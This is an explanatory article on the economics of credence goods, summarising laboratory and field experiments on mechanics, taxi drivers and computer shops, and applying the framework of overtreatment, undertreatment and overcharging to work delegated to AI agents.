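# Credence goods: how to delegate work you cannot evaluate, to human experts and to AI agents

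## What a credence good is and how its buyers come to harm

A credence good is a good or service whose buyer cannot judge, even after using it, whether it was the right one. Car repairs, surgery, legal advice and software are the usual examples. The buyer, here called the client, typically relies on the same expert to diagnose the problem and to fix it. Economists have studied this arrangement since the 1970s, mainly to learn when experts gain by cheating and what stops them. People now face the same question when they delegate work to AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision.

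The term "credence good" comes from a classification of goods by when the buyer learns their quality. Phillip Nelson set out the first two categories, search goods and experience goods, in 1970. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of search goods, which a shopper can inspect before paying, and wine as an example of experience goods, whose quality the buyer learns by using them. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. The category also depends on the buyer. A patient with medical training may be able to tell whether a proposed treatment is necessary, and so largely avoids this difficulty.

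Economists use "credence good" in two senses. In research on experts, clients do not know what they need but can observe how they fared. In *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020), for example, the customer can judge afterwards whether the service was sufficient, but not whether it was necessary. A separate literature deals with organic food, dolphin-friendly tuna and low-emission electricity, whose buyers know what they want but cannot tell whether they got it or observe any benefit from it. The definitions below come from the research on experts, although with some delegated work the client can observe almost as little as the buyer of organic food.

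### Three harms from one repair

A car's cooler leaks. Sometimes a new gasket will stop the leak, and sometimes the whole cooler has to go. The owner cannot tell which. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, use this repair to separate the ways in which a garage can do the owner harm:

- **Undertreatment** is work that is too little to solve the problem. The cooler is beyond saving, the mechanic changes only the gasket, and after a few days the leak returns.
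- **Overtreatment** is work that solves the problem but goes beyond what the client needed. A gasket would have done, and the mechanic fits a new cooler.
- **Overcharging** is billing for more or dearer work than the expert did. The mechanic fits a gasket and charges for a cooler.

Undertreatment is the only harm that buyers can detect for themselves. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, the survey that gave the field its standard model, pair each of two possible needs with each of two possible repairs and note that the client is satisfied in three of the four combinations, all except undertreatment. The owner of an overtreated car is as satisfied as the owner of a correctly repaired one.

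The harms also differ in what they cost society as a whole. In the laboratory market in *Diagnostic uncertainty and insurance coverage in credence goods markets* (Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues, 2023), the cheap service cost the expert 20, the expensive service cost 60, and a solved problem was worth 150 to the client. Suppose the gasket is the cheap service and the cooler the expensive one, and the garage charges 60 for a gasket and 100 for a cooler, one of the price lists in the experiment. An overtreated owner pays 40 too much, but the garage earns no more, because the extra 40 is wasted on a cooler the car did not need. An overcharged owner also pays 40 too much, but the garage keeps the money, so no resources are wasted. Undertreatment wastes the most, because it saves 40 on the repair but leaves the owner without a working car worth 150, a net loss of 110.

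Overcharging is a pure transfer only as long as clients keep coming. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer point out that people who fear it collect several opinions, put off repairs or leave the market altogether, all of which cause losses. Dulleck and Kerschbamer analyse the extreme case, where the owner can neither check the work nor claim anything if it fails. The garage then always fits the gasket and bills for the cooler. Owners expect this, so they will pay only what a gasket is worth to them. Suppose that a working car is worth 90 and that eight leaking coolers in ten are beyond saving. A gasket has a one-in-five chance of helping, so it is worth 18 to the owner, but it costs the garage 20. No price suits both sides, so nobody trades, although every one of those cars was worth repairing properly, even at a cost of 60. This is similar to the mechanism George Akerlof described in 1970 for markets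 in which buyers cannot tell good quality from bad.

### Verifiability and liability

Dulleck and Kerschbamer open their survey with the folk advice to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk. The purpose is to secure *verifiability*, which means that the client can confirm which service the expert performed, though not whether it was necessary. A garage that must hand over the old cooler cannot bill for a replacement it never made, provided that the part came from this car and the owner can recognize a cooler.

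*Liability* means that the expert must solve the problem or pay compensation. In its strongest form, used in the early models, the garage cannot fit a gasket when the car needs a cooler, so undertreatment is impossible. Real garages are harder to hold liable because a poor repair may last for months. A guarantee long enough to catch it will also cover breakdowns the mechanic didn't cause and give the owner less reason to look after the car.

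Each protection leaves the seller with a different temptation. A dishonest garage that is liable for the leak, but whose work nobody can check, has no reason to overtreat, because it can bill for a new cooler without buying one. Once the owner can verify the work, the garage can no longer do this, but it can earn more by fitting needless coolers, provided that coolers carry the higher profit (the next section explains how prices determine this). So asking for the old part can turn a harm that only moved money from the owner to the garage into one that wastes money on an unneeded part.

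### The expert who is honest and wrong

Everything so far assumes that the mechanic knows what the car needs. Dulleck and Kerschbamer say in a footnote that experts may differ in their ability to diagnose, but set the matter aside as less specific to credence goods. Later work usually assumes, as Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues observe, that experts can identify their clients' needs perfectly, and often at no cost. This assumption leaves out *honest error*, which is wrong work by an expert who was trying to serve the client.

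In *The Role of Diagnostic Ability in Markets for Expert Services*, Liu, Rasch and colleagues (2020) allow for diagnostic error. Some experts in their model always diagnose correctly. Others are right with a probability between one half and one, and clients cannot tell the two types apart. A weak expert can mistake a minor problem for a major one, or a major problem for a minor one. If a mechanic acts on the wrong diagnosis, the car gets a cooler it doesn't need in the first case and a gasket that doesn't fix it in the second. So overtreatment and undertreatment can both happen without anyone cheating.

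In the laboratory market of Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues, 40 percent of clients had the major problem, and in one version the diagnosis was correct 70 percent of the time. At those rates, an honest mechanic who always followed the diagnosis would sell 18 of every 100 customers a cooler they didn't need, and another 12 a gasket when they needed a cooler. The 18 would drive off in working cars, just as they would if the mechanic had cheated them. The other 12 would come back with a leak, but the leak wouldn't show whether the mechanic had misjudged the damage or skimped on the repair. In *Doing Less for More* (2025), a model of clients who shop around among experts, an excessive recommendation can likewise come from an opportunist or from an honest expert whose diagnosis was wrong.

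Even a mechanic's whole record may not show whether he is honest. With the costs in that experiment, an honest mechanic whose diagnoses are right less than about 65 percent of the time does best to ignore them and fit a new cooler every time, because a failed repair costs more than an unnecessary cooler. His record then looks the same as a dishonest mechanic's. A later failure doesn't prove wrongdoing either. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (Emons 1997) gives the example of a wisdom tooth that starts to hurt although it was in perfect condition at the last checkup.

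The distinction matters because many safeguards work by removing the reward for cheating. They can do little for the 30 customers in 100 whose mechanic was already trying to get it right.

### Three questions for delegated work

The car repair yields a short test for any piece of work that a client hands over:

1. Can the client see what the expert did? If not, overcharging is possible.
2. Can the client see whether the problem is solved? If not, undertreatment can go unnoticed.
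3. Can the client learn whether less would have sufficed? If not, overtreatment can go unnoticed.

For the leaking cooler, the answers are yes (with the old part in the trunk), yes (after a few weeks of driving) and no. The answers differ quite a bit among four jobs that people might give to an AI agent.

| Job | See what the agent did? | See whether the problem is solved? | Learn whether less would have sufficed? |
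|---|---|---|---|
| Program with a full test suite | Yes, line by line | Yes, as far as the tests reach | Largely, by removing pieces and rerunning the tests |
| Security review | The findings, but not how thorough the search was | Only when it turns out not to be | Rarely |
| Tax opinion | The text, but not the care behind it | Only if the tax authority looks | Not without another adviser |
| Literature review | The works cited, but not those left out | In part | Rarely |

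The program is barely a credence good, because the client can use its test suite, a set of automatic checks that the finished code must pass, to find surplus work as well as faults. A car owner cannot take the new cooler out again to see whether replacing the gasket alone would have been enough. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) looked for surplus work in 7,660 successful patches (sets of changes to existing code) by 18 AI models. They removed each block of changes in turn, reran the tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed. On a standard benchmark of 500 Python tasks, an average of 11 percent of the agents' code blocks were unneeded, compared with about 14 percent for the human developers who had originally solved the same tasks.

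But the verdict is only as reliable as the tests. When Goel and colleagues probed the supposedly unneeded blocks, 89 percent of them changed how the program behaved, and under a stricter check the comparison with human developers reversed. A patch can also pass every available test and still break an unwritten business rule, a problem that *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) addresses. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers of three open-source projects judged patches by agents that date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and are now well out of date. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests, some only for poor style.

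It also matters who writes the tests. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at cases where projects had accepted an agent's fix for slow software. In 17 of 28 cases, the accompanying tests also passed on the old code, so they could not have shown that the fix worked. A client who lets the agent write the tests is in the same position as a car owner whose mechanic both diagnoses the fault and repairs it.

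A security review is a credence good in nearly every respect. The client can often confirm a reported hole by exploiting it, but a clean report reads the same whether the code is safe, the agent missed something or the agent hardly looked. One case in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) shows how easily a reviewer could miss a hole in good faith. A coding agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2 assumed that a permission check guarded every change to a playlist. The check covered only changes to the tracks, so the agent's patch still let other users overwrite a public playlist's descriptive data. A reviewer who shared that assumption would have passed the code.

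*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) describes a faulty patch that passed a purpose-built test because the test covered only part of the required behavior, and concludes that a pass proves less than a fail. It also describes the opposite error, in which unverified notes included a risk warning about a correct patch. A client who pays to fix a problem that doesn't exist has bought overtreatment, and will probably feel safer afterward.

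A client can read every word of a tax opinion and still not know whether it is sound or reckless. The client learns whether the position holds up only if the tax authority examines the return, perhaps years later, and many clients never find out. Excess caution is even harder to detect. A client who restructures a business on an agent's advice and then hears nothing from the authority cannot tell whether the restructuring prevented a dispute or whether there would have been none anyway.

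A client can check only part of the quality of a literature review. The client can open any cited paper to confirm that it exists and supports the sentence that cites it, and checking a small random sample of citations reveals a good deal about the rest. If the agent says it read two hundred papers, a log of its searches and downloads can partly confirm the claim. But sampling the citations can't reveal a study that the agent never found, or found and left out.

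## Setting prices and liability so that cheating does not pay

Whether a garage gains by cheating depends on its price list and on what it owes the owner if the repair fails. Dulleck and Kerschbamer worked out which combinations leave a selfish expert with no reason to do the wrong work. Five years later, Dulleck and colleagues tested a numerical version of the model on students. Liability worked about as well as the model predicted, but letting customers verify which work was done had almost no effect.

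Their numbers can be applied to the leaking cooler. A working car is worth 10 to its owner. A gasket costs the garage 2 and a new cooler costs it 6. Everyone knows that half of all leaking cars need a new cooler, but no owner knows whether their own car does. The garage posts a whole-number price for each repair, and the owner sees both prices before deciding whether to bring the car in. If the owner stays away, each side gets 1.6, the value of whatever else they could have done. If the owner comes, the garage learns at no cost what the car needs, carries out one of the two repairs and charges one of the two prices.

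Honest work would cost the garage 4 on average and produce a car worth 10. That leaves 6 for the owner and the garage to divide, compared with 3.2 if they don't trade. So every owner ought to come in if the garage will do the right work.

### What a selfish garage does under each set of rules

Without a safeguard, the garage fits a gasket in every car and charges for a cooler. This fixes the car half the time, so it is worth 5 to the owner on average. The owner would get 1.6 by staying at home, so will pay at most 3. At that price the garage earns 1, less than the 1.6 it would get by not trading, so nobody trades.

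If the garage is liable but the owner can't see any of the work, the garage does the right repair and bills for a cooler every time. The owner can therefore count on a working car at the higher of the two posted prices, and will pay up to 8 for it. The garage charges 8, spends 4 on average and keeps 4. Since it never charges the lower price, the list amounts to one price for any leak, which economists call a *uniform price*. An owner whose car needs only a gasket pays a lot for it, but knows the price beforehand and gets the right repair.

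Verifiability without liability works differently. The garage has to bill for the part it fitted, so it now compares *mark-ups*, meaning the price of each repair minus its cost:

| Price of gasket and cooler | Profit on gasket | Profit on cooler | What a selfish garage fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 10 | 4 | 4 | Whatever the car needs |
| 6 and 8 | 4 | 2 | Always a gasket |
| 3 and 8 | 1 | 2 | Always a cooler |

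With *equal mark-up prices*, such as 6 for a gasket and 10 for a cooler, the garage earns the same from either repair, so it gains nothing by choosing the wrong one. Lowering the price of a cooler to 8 would leave the owner worse off, because the garage would then earn twice as much on a gasket as on a cooler. It would fit gaskets in all cars, and the owner would pay 6 for a repair worth 5 on average.

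A selfish garage would choose to post the honest list, as long as owners can work out which repairs each list will lead it to make. If owners expect a gasket every time, they will pay at most 3, which leaves the garage a profit of 1. If they expect a cooler every time, they will pay up to 8, which leaves a profit of 2. With the honest list's prices of 6 and 10, they expect the right repair at an average price of 8, and the garage earns 4. Because the garage has no rivals here, it can keep nearly all the gains from trade, so it does best with the prices that make those gains largest.

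If the garage is liable and the owner can also check the work, the garage can profit from cheating only by overtreating. It has no reason to do so if the mark-up on the cooler is no higher than on the other repair. Prices of 7 and 9, or of 8 for either repair, therefore work as well as 6 and 10, and even 6 and 8 becomes safe.

Competition lowers these prices but doesn't change the garage's incentives under each price list. The predicted uniform price falls from 8 to about 5, and the equal mark-up prices fall from 6 and 10 to about 3 and 7. With no safeguard, competition restores trade, because a garage that attracts two owners at a price of 3 earns 2. But every car still gets a gasket, and the market achieves less than a seventh of the possible gains.

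### The assumptions behind the result

The model assumes that diagnosis is free and perfect, that all clients are alike, and that a client who has heard the diagnosis must accept the repair. Dulleck and Kerschbamer drop the second and third assumptions, one at a time.

When clients differ, a garage without rivals can profit by giving some of them worse advice. Suppose that owners can verify the work, and that newer cars have a one-in-five chance of needing a cooler while older cars have a four-in-five chance. The owners know which kind of car they have, but the garage does not. The highest equal mark-up prices that every owner will accept are 5.2 and 9.2, which earn the garage 3.2 per car. The garage can earn more by letting owners choose between a new cooler for 8.4 with no diagnosis and an honest diagnosis at equal mark-up prices of 7.6 and 11.6. Owners of older cars choose the cooler,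 since the diagnosis option would cost them 10.8 on average. Owners of newer cars expect to pay 8.4 either way, so they are willing to choose the diagnosis. If half the cars are old, the garage now earns an average of 4 per car, and one in five older cars gets a cooler it didn't need.

Nobody has lied to the owners of the older cars, who knowingly chose the cheaper offer. The waste comes from the garage's market power and disappears if garages compete. Dulleck and Kerschbamer find that if clients differ instead in how much they value a working car, some receive too little work rather than too much.

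In that example, the owner of a newer car that turns out to need a cooler pays 11.6 for something worth 10. An owner who had not committed to the repair before the diagnosis would refuse. The standard prices of 6 and 10 create the same problem. An owner who learns that the car needs a cooler gains nothing by going ahead, and would do better to leave if the 1.6 were still available. Dulleck and Kerschbamer had concluded that equal mark-up prices work even without commitment. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, drawing on a 2014 model by Fong and colleagues, add that a garage without rivals may have to abandon such prices once clients can refuse, and may then earn more from a price list that leads to the wrong work. Competition eases the problem by pushing prices towards cost, which gives owners little reason to leave.

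A uniform price has a different weakness. Owners who need a gasket pay part of the bill for those who need a cooler. If owners can take their cars elsewhere after a diagnosis, a rival can offer cheap gaskets and send everyone else away. Owners will try the gasket specialist first, and the half who need a cooler will then pay for a second diagnosis at another garage. All the cars still get the right repair. With the costs used here, the market splits like this if a visit and diagnosis cost less than 2. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention a possible real case, in which backyard garages do small repairs and certified dealers do everything.

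Dulleck and Kerschbamer also assume that an expert who earns the same either way will do the right work. Equal mark-ups remove the garage's reason to cheat but don't give it a reason to be honest.

### Testing the rules on 936 students

Dulleck and colleagues recruited 936 undergraduates and made half sellers and half clients. They switched liability, verifiability, competition and reputation on or off in every combination, which gave 16 conditions. Each student took part in only one condition, playing 16 rounds in a group of four sellers and four clients, and earned 14 euros on average. After each round the clients learned how much they had made, which revealed undertreatment but not overtreatment.

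In the simplest version, the computer paired each client with a random seller, and the client could not tell whether they had met in an earlier round. Efficiency in the table is the market's gain over staying out, as a share of the largest possible gain.

| Safeguard | Prediction | Clients who traded | Efficiency | Undertreatment, among clients who needed the expensive service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
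| None | No trade | 45% | 18% | 53% |
| Verifiability | Full trade, right work | 50% | 16% | 60% |
| Liability | Full trade, right work | 82% | 84% | Impossible |
| Both | Full trade, right work | 82% | 81% | Impossible |

Liability worked mostly as the model predicted. Under liability alone, more than 80 percent of the price lists that clients accepted had a higher price of exactly 8, the predicted value. Sellers billed for the expensive service in three out of four cases where they could overcharge without being caught, but they hardly ever overtreated.

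Verifiability made no significant difference to trade or efficiency. Without liability, clients earned about 1 per round whether or not they could check the work, and would have earned 1.6 by not trading. They were slow to learn this. Even after being undertreated, 32 percent traded again in the next round, compared with 57 percent after a service that had solved their problem.

The result contradicts the common advice to ask for the old part. A seller who has to show the part can still fit a gasket when the car needed a cooler. In a footnote, Dulleck and colleagues call the contradiction somewhat ironic, since two of them had written the survey that endorsed the advice.

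The market without safeguards, however, did better than predicted. The model assumes that no seller is honest, yet 27 percent of sellers in this market did the right work in every round. With verifiability, only 16 percent did, and more than a third always supplied the cheap service.

### What competition and reputation added

In the competitive markets, clients saw the prices of all four sellers and chose among them. In the markets with reputation, clients could recognize a seller they had dealt with before, but did not know how that seller had treated others. The efficiency figures show that neither competition nor reputation could do much in place of liability.

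| Safeguard | Neither | Reputation | Competition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| Liability | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |
| Liability and verifiability | 81% | 71% | 88% | 93% |

Competition cut prices by about 2 and brought many more clients into the market. Without a safeguard, the extra trade did clients little good. Although 73 percent of them traded, 73 percent of those who needed the expensive service got the cheap one. Choosing the cheapest seller does not help if all the sellers undertreat. Under liability, nearly every client traded and the gains went to the clients. Sellers undercut one another so much that they earned less than they would have by staying out, so some would presumably have left a real market.

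Reputation increased clients' trust but did not make sellers much more honest. With no other safeguard, it raised the share of clients who traded from 45 to 63 percent and reduced overcharging from 88 to 62 percent of cases, but undertreatment stayed above 50 percent. Reputation seemed to help more when clients could also verify the work. Undertreatment then fell from 60 to 38 percent, and to 36 percent when sellers also competed, but only the drop with competition was statistically significant.

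Reputation had worked much better in earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, where buyers detected every instance of cheating. A client who buys a credence good often can't detect cheating, and may go back to a seller who was just lucky that the problem was minor. Dulleck and colleagues also point out that their clients could not share their experiences with each other, and leave open whether public ratings would have done more.

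Liability was perfectly enforced in this experiment, and clients never had to prove a claim. Real clients have to prove that the problem persists and that the expert is to blame. A court can't easily confirm, for instance, that a patient is still in pain. The 84 percent figure is therefore better read as what liability can achieve when experts can't avoid it.

### Why showing the work was not enough

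Verifiability seems to have failed because sellers posted the wrong prices. Only about 4 percent of the price lists had equal mark-ups, while roughly 95 percent gave the seller a higher profit on the cheap service. The most common list, at 38 percent, charged 6 for the cheap service and 8 for the expensive one, which tempts the seller to undertreat. Clients who reasoned as the model assumes would have turned it down.

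But this doesn't explain why sellers chose such prices. It also can't explain why, on the rare occasions when they posted equal mark-ups and so earned the same from both services, they still overtreated 40 percent of the clients who needed the cheap one.

Both puzzles make more sense if sellers care how their own earnings compare with the client's. Prices of 6 and 8 look fair because an honest seller who did the right work would earn the same as the client, 4 each when the problem is minor and 2 each when it is major. Under the predicted prices of 6 and 10, the seller would still earn 4 when the problem is major, but the client would earn nothing.

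Sellers who posted equal mark-up prices most often charged 4 for the cheap service and 8 for the expensive one, which gave them a profit of 2 on either. A client with a minor problem makes 6 from the cheap service, three times as much as the seller, but only 2 from the expensive one, the same as the seller. Supplying the expensive service unnecessarily wastes 4 but doesn't reduce the seller's profit, so a seller who resents being worse off than the client may well do it.

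Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck (2016), in *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods*, tested this explanation by taking the choice of prices away from the sellers. The computer fixed the price of the expensive service at 8 and varied the price of the cheap one between 3 and 7. The 53 sellers whose behavior was consistent enough to classify fell into these groups:

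- 26 did the right work when it cost them nothing, and 13 of these did so even when it reduced their own profit.
- 13 chose whatever brought the two sides' earnings closer together, and 10 of these gave up money to do it.
- 9 followed their own profit and showed no clear leaning when it was not at stake.
- 3 tended to harm the client when it was free to do so.
- 2 preferred unequal earnings.

The standard model describes only the 13 sellers, less than a quarter of the total, who followed their profit when it was at stake and served the client when it was not. Kerschbamer and colleagues use this mix of seller types to explain why the safeguards performed so differently. With no safeguard, the model predicts the worst possible behavior, so kind sellers improve on it and spiteful ones can't make it worse. With equal mark-ups, it predicts the best possible behavior, so kind sellers can't improve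 on it, but envious or spiteful ones can do harm at no cost to themselves. Liability leaves little room for kindness or spite to change the outcome. A liable seller whose work the client can't see could still fit a needless cooler, but this would cost the seller 4 and leave the client's bill unchanged, so even a spiteful seller has no reason to do it.

The explanation is convincing for the overtreatment at equal mark-ups but less complete for the undertreatment, which caused most of the damage. Once a seller had posted prices of 6 and 8 and a client had accepted them, self-interest alone was enough to lead the seller to do the wrong work. Clients therefore also contributed to the failure by being willing to accept such prices.

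Some sellers behave well whatever the rules, so Kerschbamer and colleagues suggest choosing experts for their attitude to clients as well as their training. They propose a record of volunteer work as one sign of this attitude, reasoning that volunteering takes less effort for people who care about others. An AI agent has no such record, and researchers would need separate experiments to test how far it favours the client's interests.

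### What the client has to know

A client who relies on liability and a uniform price must be able to tell whether the problem is solved and make a claim if it isn't. The client doesn't need to know which repair the garage carried out or what either one costs the garage. But the quoted price needs to be binding. Competition lowers the uniform price to about 5, which is less than the 6 that a cooler costs the garage, so a garage that could back out after the diagnosis would accept only the cars that need gaskets. A client with a fixed quote should therefore ask whether it still holds if the job turns out to be a big one.

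Equal mark-up prices require far more, because the client must be able to see which service the expert performed and know what each service costs the expert, or at least the difference between those costs. Dulleck and Kerschbamer admit in a footnote that this is "a very strong assumption", made by everyone who models verifiability.

A small mistake about the seller's costs can undermine the equal mark-up rule. When the computer set prices of 4 and 8, which gave equal mark-ups, sellers undertreated 10 percent of the clients who needed the expensive service in one version of the experiment and 24 percent in the other. At prices of 5 and 8, they undertreated 74 and 78 percent. A client who believed that the cheap service cost the seller 3 rather than 2 would have thought that 5 and 8 gave equal mark-ups.

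Costs also change with how busy the expert is. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's example, a taxi driver who takes a detour loses other fares at rush hour but almost nothing when the streets are empty. In a garage with a full order book, every hour spent on one car is an hour not spent on another. Every repair there has to earn the same profit per hour, and a standard hourly rate comes close to ensuring that. In an idle garage the same rate rewards the longest job, because the mechanic would otherwise be earning nothing. To remove that incentive, the garage would have to make the same profit on replacing a fuse as on replacing an engine, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer doubt that customers would accept such a high price for a fuse. A client who pays an AI agent by the amount of text it processes has a similar problem, because the client sees the price but not the provider's computing costs or how much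 of its capacity is idle.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer offered no general solution for clients who don't know the expert's costs, but ended by advising them to choose an expert with a long queue.

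## Finding out how often human experts cheat

Laboratory markets can show which rules make sellers more likely to cheat, but not how often working experts do it. Replacing the students with professionals only partly helps, because professionals in a laboratory still know that economists are watching them. In 2014, Beck and colleagues had 96 car mechanics play the seller in the experiment described above. Kerschbamer and Sutter's 2017 survey, also called *The Economics of Credence Goods*, reports that the mechanics responded to liability and verifiability much as the students had, but overtreated more often at first.

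Undercover field experiments avoid this problem. Researchers choose a task whose correct solution they know, often because they created the fault themselves, and take it to many experts who believe they are serving an ordinary customer. They vary only one feature of the visit, such as what the customer says on arrival. A careless expert should make as many mistakes with one kind of customer as with another, so carelessness alone can't explain a bill that depends on what the customer said.

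### Passengers who don't know the way

Taxi rides suit this method because drivers rarely misunderstand what the passenger needs, and a detour has no value as a precaution. The first version of *What Drives Taxi Drivers* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2011) gave these reasons for studying taxis in Athens. The drivers also had a clear motive to take detours, because they kept the whole fare and earned about 37 cents a minute after fuel on a detour, compared with 16 cents in a traffic jam.

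The full experiment covered 348 rides on 16 routes. Three undercover passengers at a time took separate taxis from the same stand to the same destination, a minute or two apart. The "local" named the destination in Greek and said nothing else. The "non-local" also spoke Greek, but asked whether the driver knew the place and said he did not know the city. The "foreigner" said the same thing in English. Taxi fares follow the same rules all over Greece, so a driver could expect a Greek visitor to know the fares but not the route, and a foreigner to know neither. Hidden GPS loggers recorded each route, which let the researchers separate detours (overtreatment) from false charges (overcharging).

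Drivers took both kinds of visitor on detours about twice as long as those they took with locals. Kerschbamer and Sutter report that drivers overcharged 23 percent of foreigners but only 6 percent of Greek passengers. The detours were mostly small and cost less than a euro on average. A false charge added about 3 euros, or a quarter of the fare.

Balafoutas and Kerschbamer estimate that about 45 percent of drivers took at least a short detour. Some of these detours were probably innocent, because each ride was compared with the shortest of the three. Only 11 percent of drivers overcharged. Even among foreign passengers, who were unlikely to meet the same driver again, more than three in four paid the correct fare for the distance driven.

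Kerschbamer and Sutter say they can't rule out that some drivers overcharged foreigners because they disliked them. But dislike of foreigners doesn't explain the detours, since drivers took Greek visitors on them too. The passengers also dressed to look richer or poorer, with a suit and briefcase or casual clothes and a backpack. The first 174 rides suggested that drivers cheated richer-looking passengers more, but the published article, *What Drives Taxi Drivers* (2013), found no effect of apparent income.

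### Customers whose bill someone else pays

*Insurance causes costs of services to rise* (University of Cologne, 2016) describes an experiment in which Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter tested the effect of insurance on computer repairs in Austria. They took identical computers, each with a destroyed memory module and no other fault, to 61 randomly selected shops. All customers asked for a receipt, but some added that they needed it because their insurance would cover the cost.

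The average bill was €70.17 without insurance and €128.68 with it. In five cases, shops made useless extra repairs for insured customers, and these bills averaged about €200. But most of the difference came from billed working time. Among the 27 shops that listed working time, the average was 33 minutes without insurance and 61 minutes with it, and the extra time accounted for about 70 percent of the extra cost. An invoice can't show whether the technician worked longer or only wrote down more time, so some of the extra time may have been overtreatment rather than overcharging.

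Economists call insured people's tendency to worry less about costs *moral hazard*. Here the sellers anticipated that tendency and charged more, which the researchers call *second-degree moral hazard*. When the researchers surveyed 15 repair shops about the higher bills, most chose the explanation that insured customers care less about keeping costs down.

This can happen without insurance, too. In a later experiment with taxis in Athens, Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter found that drivers were about 13 percent more likely to overcharge passengers who mentioned that their employer would reimburse the fare (*Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*, 2017).

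A 2014 study of Chinese hospitals by Lu found that doctors wrote more expensive prescriptions for insured patients than for uninsured ones, but only when the doctors received a share of the drug sales. A seller might also do more for insured clients out of kindness, because they can afford better service, but this result suggests that kindness was not the main reason in these hospitals.

### Customers who bring their own diagnosis

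Clients might do better against experts who exploit ignorance if they look up the problem first. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023) tested this in five German cities in 2015 and 2016, in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*. They pushed the memory modules of 12 refurbished laptops slightly out of their slots, so that the laptops showed a black screen and beeped when switched on. Pushing the modules back in fixed the problem. Of 30 shops they surveyed later, 28 called the fault easy or very easy to diagnose.

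Web pages about such beeps gave two possible causes, first the memory and then the main board, which is much more expensive to repair. The researchers emailed each shop before an assistant dropped off the laptop, and varied the email's content. The table covers the 117 shops that provided a service.

| What the email added | Average bill | Shops that claimed an unrelated repair |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €38 | 3 of 24 |
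| "I think it's the memory" (correct) | €45 | 1 of 24 |
| Go ahead if it costs less than €50 | €47 | 1 of 23 |
| "I think it's the main board" (wrong) | €85, or €67 without one bill of €450 | 5 of 22 |
| Go ahead if it costs less than €200 | €87 | 5 of 24 |

The correct guess didn't save the customer any money, even though not every shop was honest without it. The usual diagnosis fee, about €36, should have covered the whole job, yet 42 percent of the shops that received no hint charged more. Some of them may have had higher fees. Kerschbamer and colleagues suggest that the correct guess was too vague to help, since a shop could still claim that a memory module was broken and needed replacing.

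The wrong guess raised the average bill by about €29 even without the €450 outlier. But it also named an expensive part, and the results for price limits suggest that this mattered more than the guess being wrong. Customers who named a €200 limit offered no diagnosis, and their bills rose by €49. Shops claimed five unrelated repairs in that group, and four involved the main board. The group that had mentioned the main board also had four such claims, while none of the five unrelated repairs in the other three groups involved it. These numbers are small, but they suggest that shops invented an expensive fault when they thought the customer was prepared to pay for one. A wrong guess that pointed to a cheap part might not have raised the bill.

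A 2011 model by Hyndman and Ozerturk predicts this pattern. As Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe the model, clients who already believe their problem is serious are more willing to accept an expensive recommendation. If the expert can see what clients believe, he cheats this group most often, clients who know nothing less often, and clients who expect a minor problem least often.

### What this means for clients with a chatbot's diagnosis

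A chatbot may diagnose a computer more accurately than a web page about beeps, but in the German experiment even a more accurate diagnosis would not have been worth sharing with the shop. A customer who shared guesses that were right nine times in ten would have paid about €47 on average, compared with €38 for saying nothing. A more specific diagnosis, such as "the memory modules have come loose and need pushing back in", would make it harder for a shop to invent a repair. The experiment didn't test a diagnosis that specific, and a customer who had one might not need the shop.

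Balafoutas and Kerschbamer conclude that clients who aren't certain about their problem should keep quiet. This fits the taxi results, where local passengers did well by naming their destination and saying nothing more. The advice conflicts with *Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas, 2013), which suggested that car owners memorize some technical terms to seem knowledgeable. A customer who uses the term for an expensive part may end up paying for that part.

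Some kinds of knowledge do help when the client reveals them. Currie and colleagues sent students with identical flu-like complaints to doctors in Chinese hospitals, who profited from the drugs they prescribed. When the students showed they knew about antibiotic misuse, the share prescribed antibiotics fell from 64 to 39 percent. Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, point out that such knowledge applies to any patient with flu, whereas the right treatment for a tooth depends on the particular tooth. Taxi fares are like the guidance on antibiotics, because anyone can look them up and the driver knows they can.

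A client can therefore use a chatbot to look up the usual diagnosis fee or the relevant guidelines, and ask the expert about those. It is safer to save the chatbot's guess about the client's own case for checking the bill afterwards.

Keeping quiet about a guess can slow down an honest expert. Of the 30 surveyed shops, 19 said a correct guess would not, or probably would not, shorten the repair, but some of the others might have found it useful. A guess could matter more for a harder problem. The client should still describe all the symptoms, as the German customers did when they mentioned the fall, the black screen and the beeps.

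### Whether ratings identify honest shops

Customers leave reviews even when they can't judge whether a repair was necessary. The laboratory experiment by Dulleck and colleagues left open whether public ratings would keep sellers honest. Kerschbamer and colleagues looked for evidence by taking a laptop with the same fault to each of 58 Berlin shops that had at least three online reviews. All the shops fixed the laptop, but those rated below the median charged €59.52 on average, while those rated above it charged €43.48.

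The reviewers mostly rated what they could observe, especially whether the staff were friendly and whether the repair had worked. Shops that did well on these points apparently also tended to charge less for work that customers couldn't judge. The first part of the experiment suggests that poorly rated shops weren't just expensive, since the shops with more bad reviews raised their prices most when the customer guessed wrong or named the high limit.

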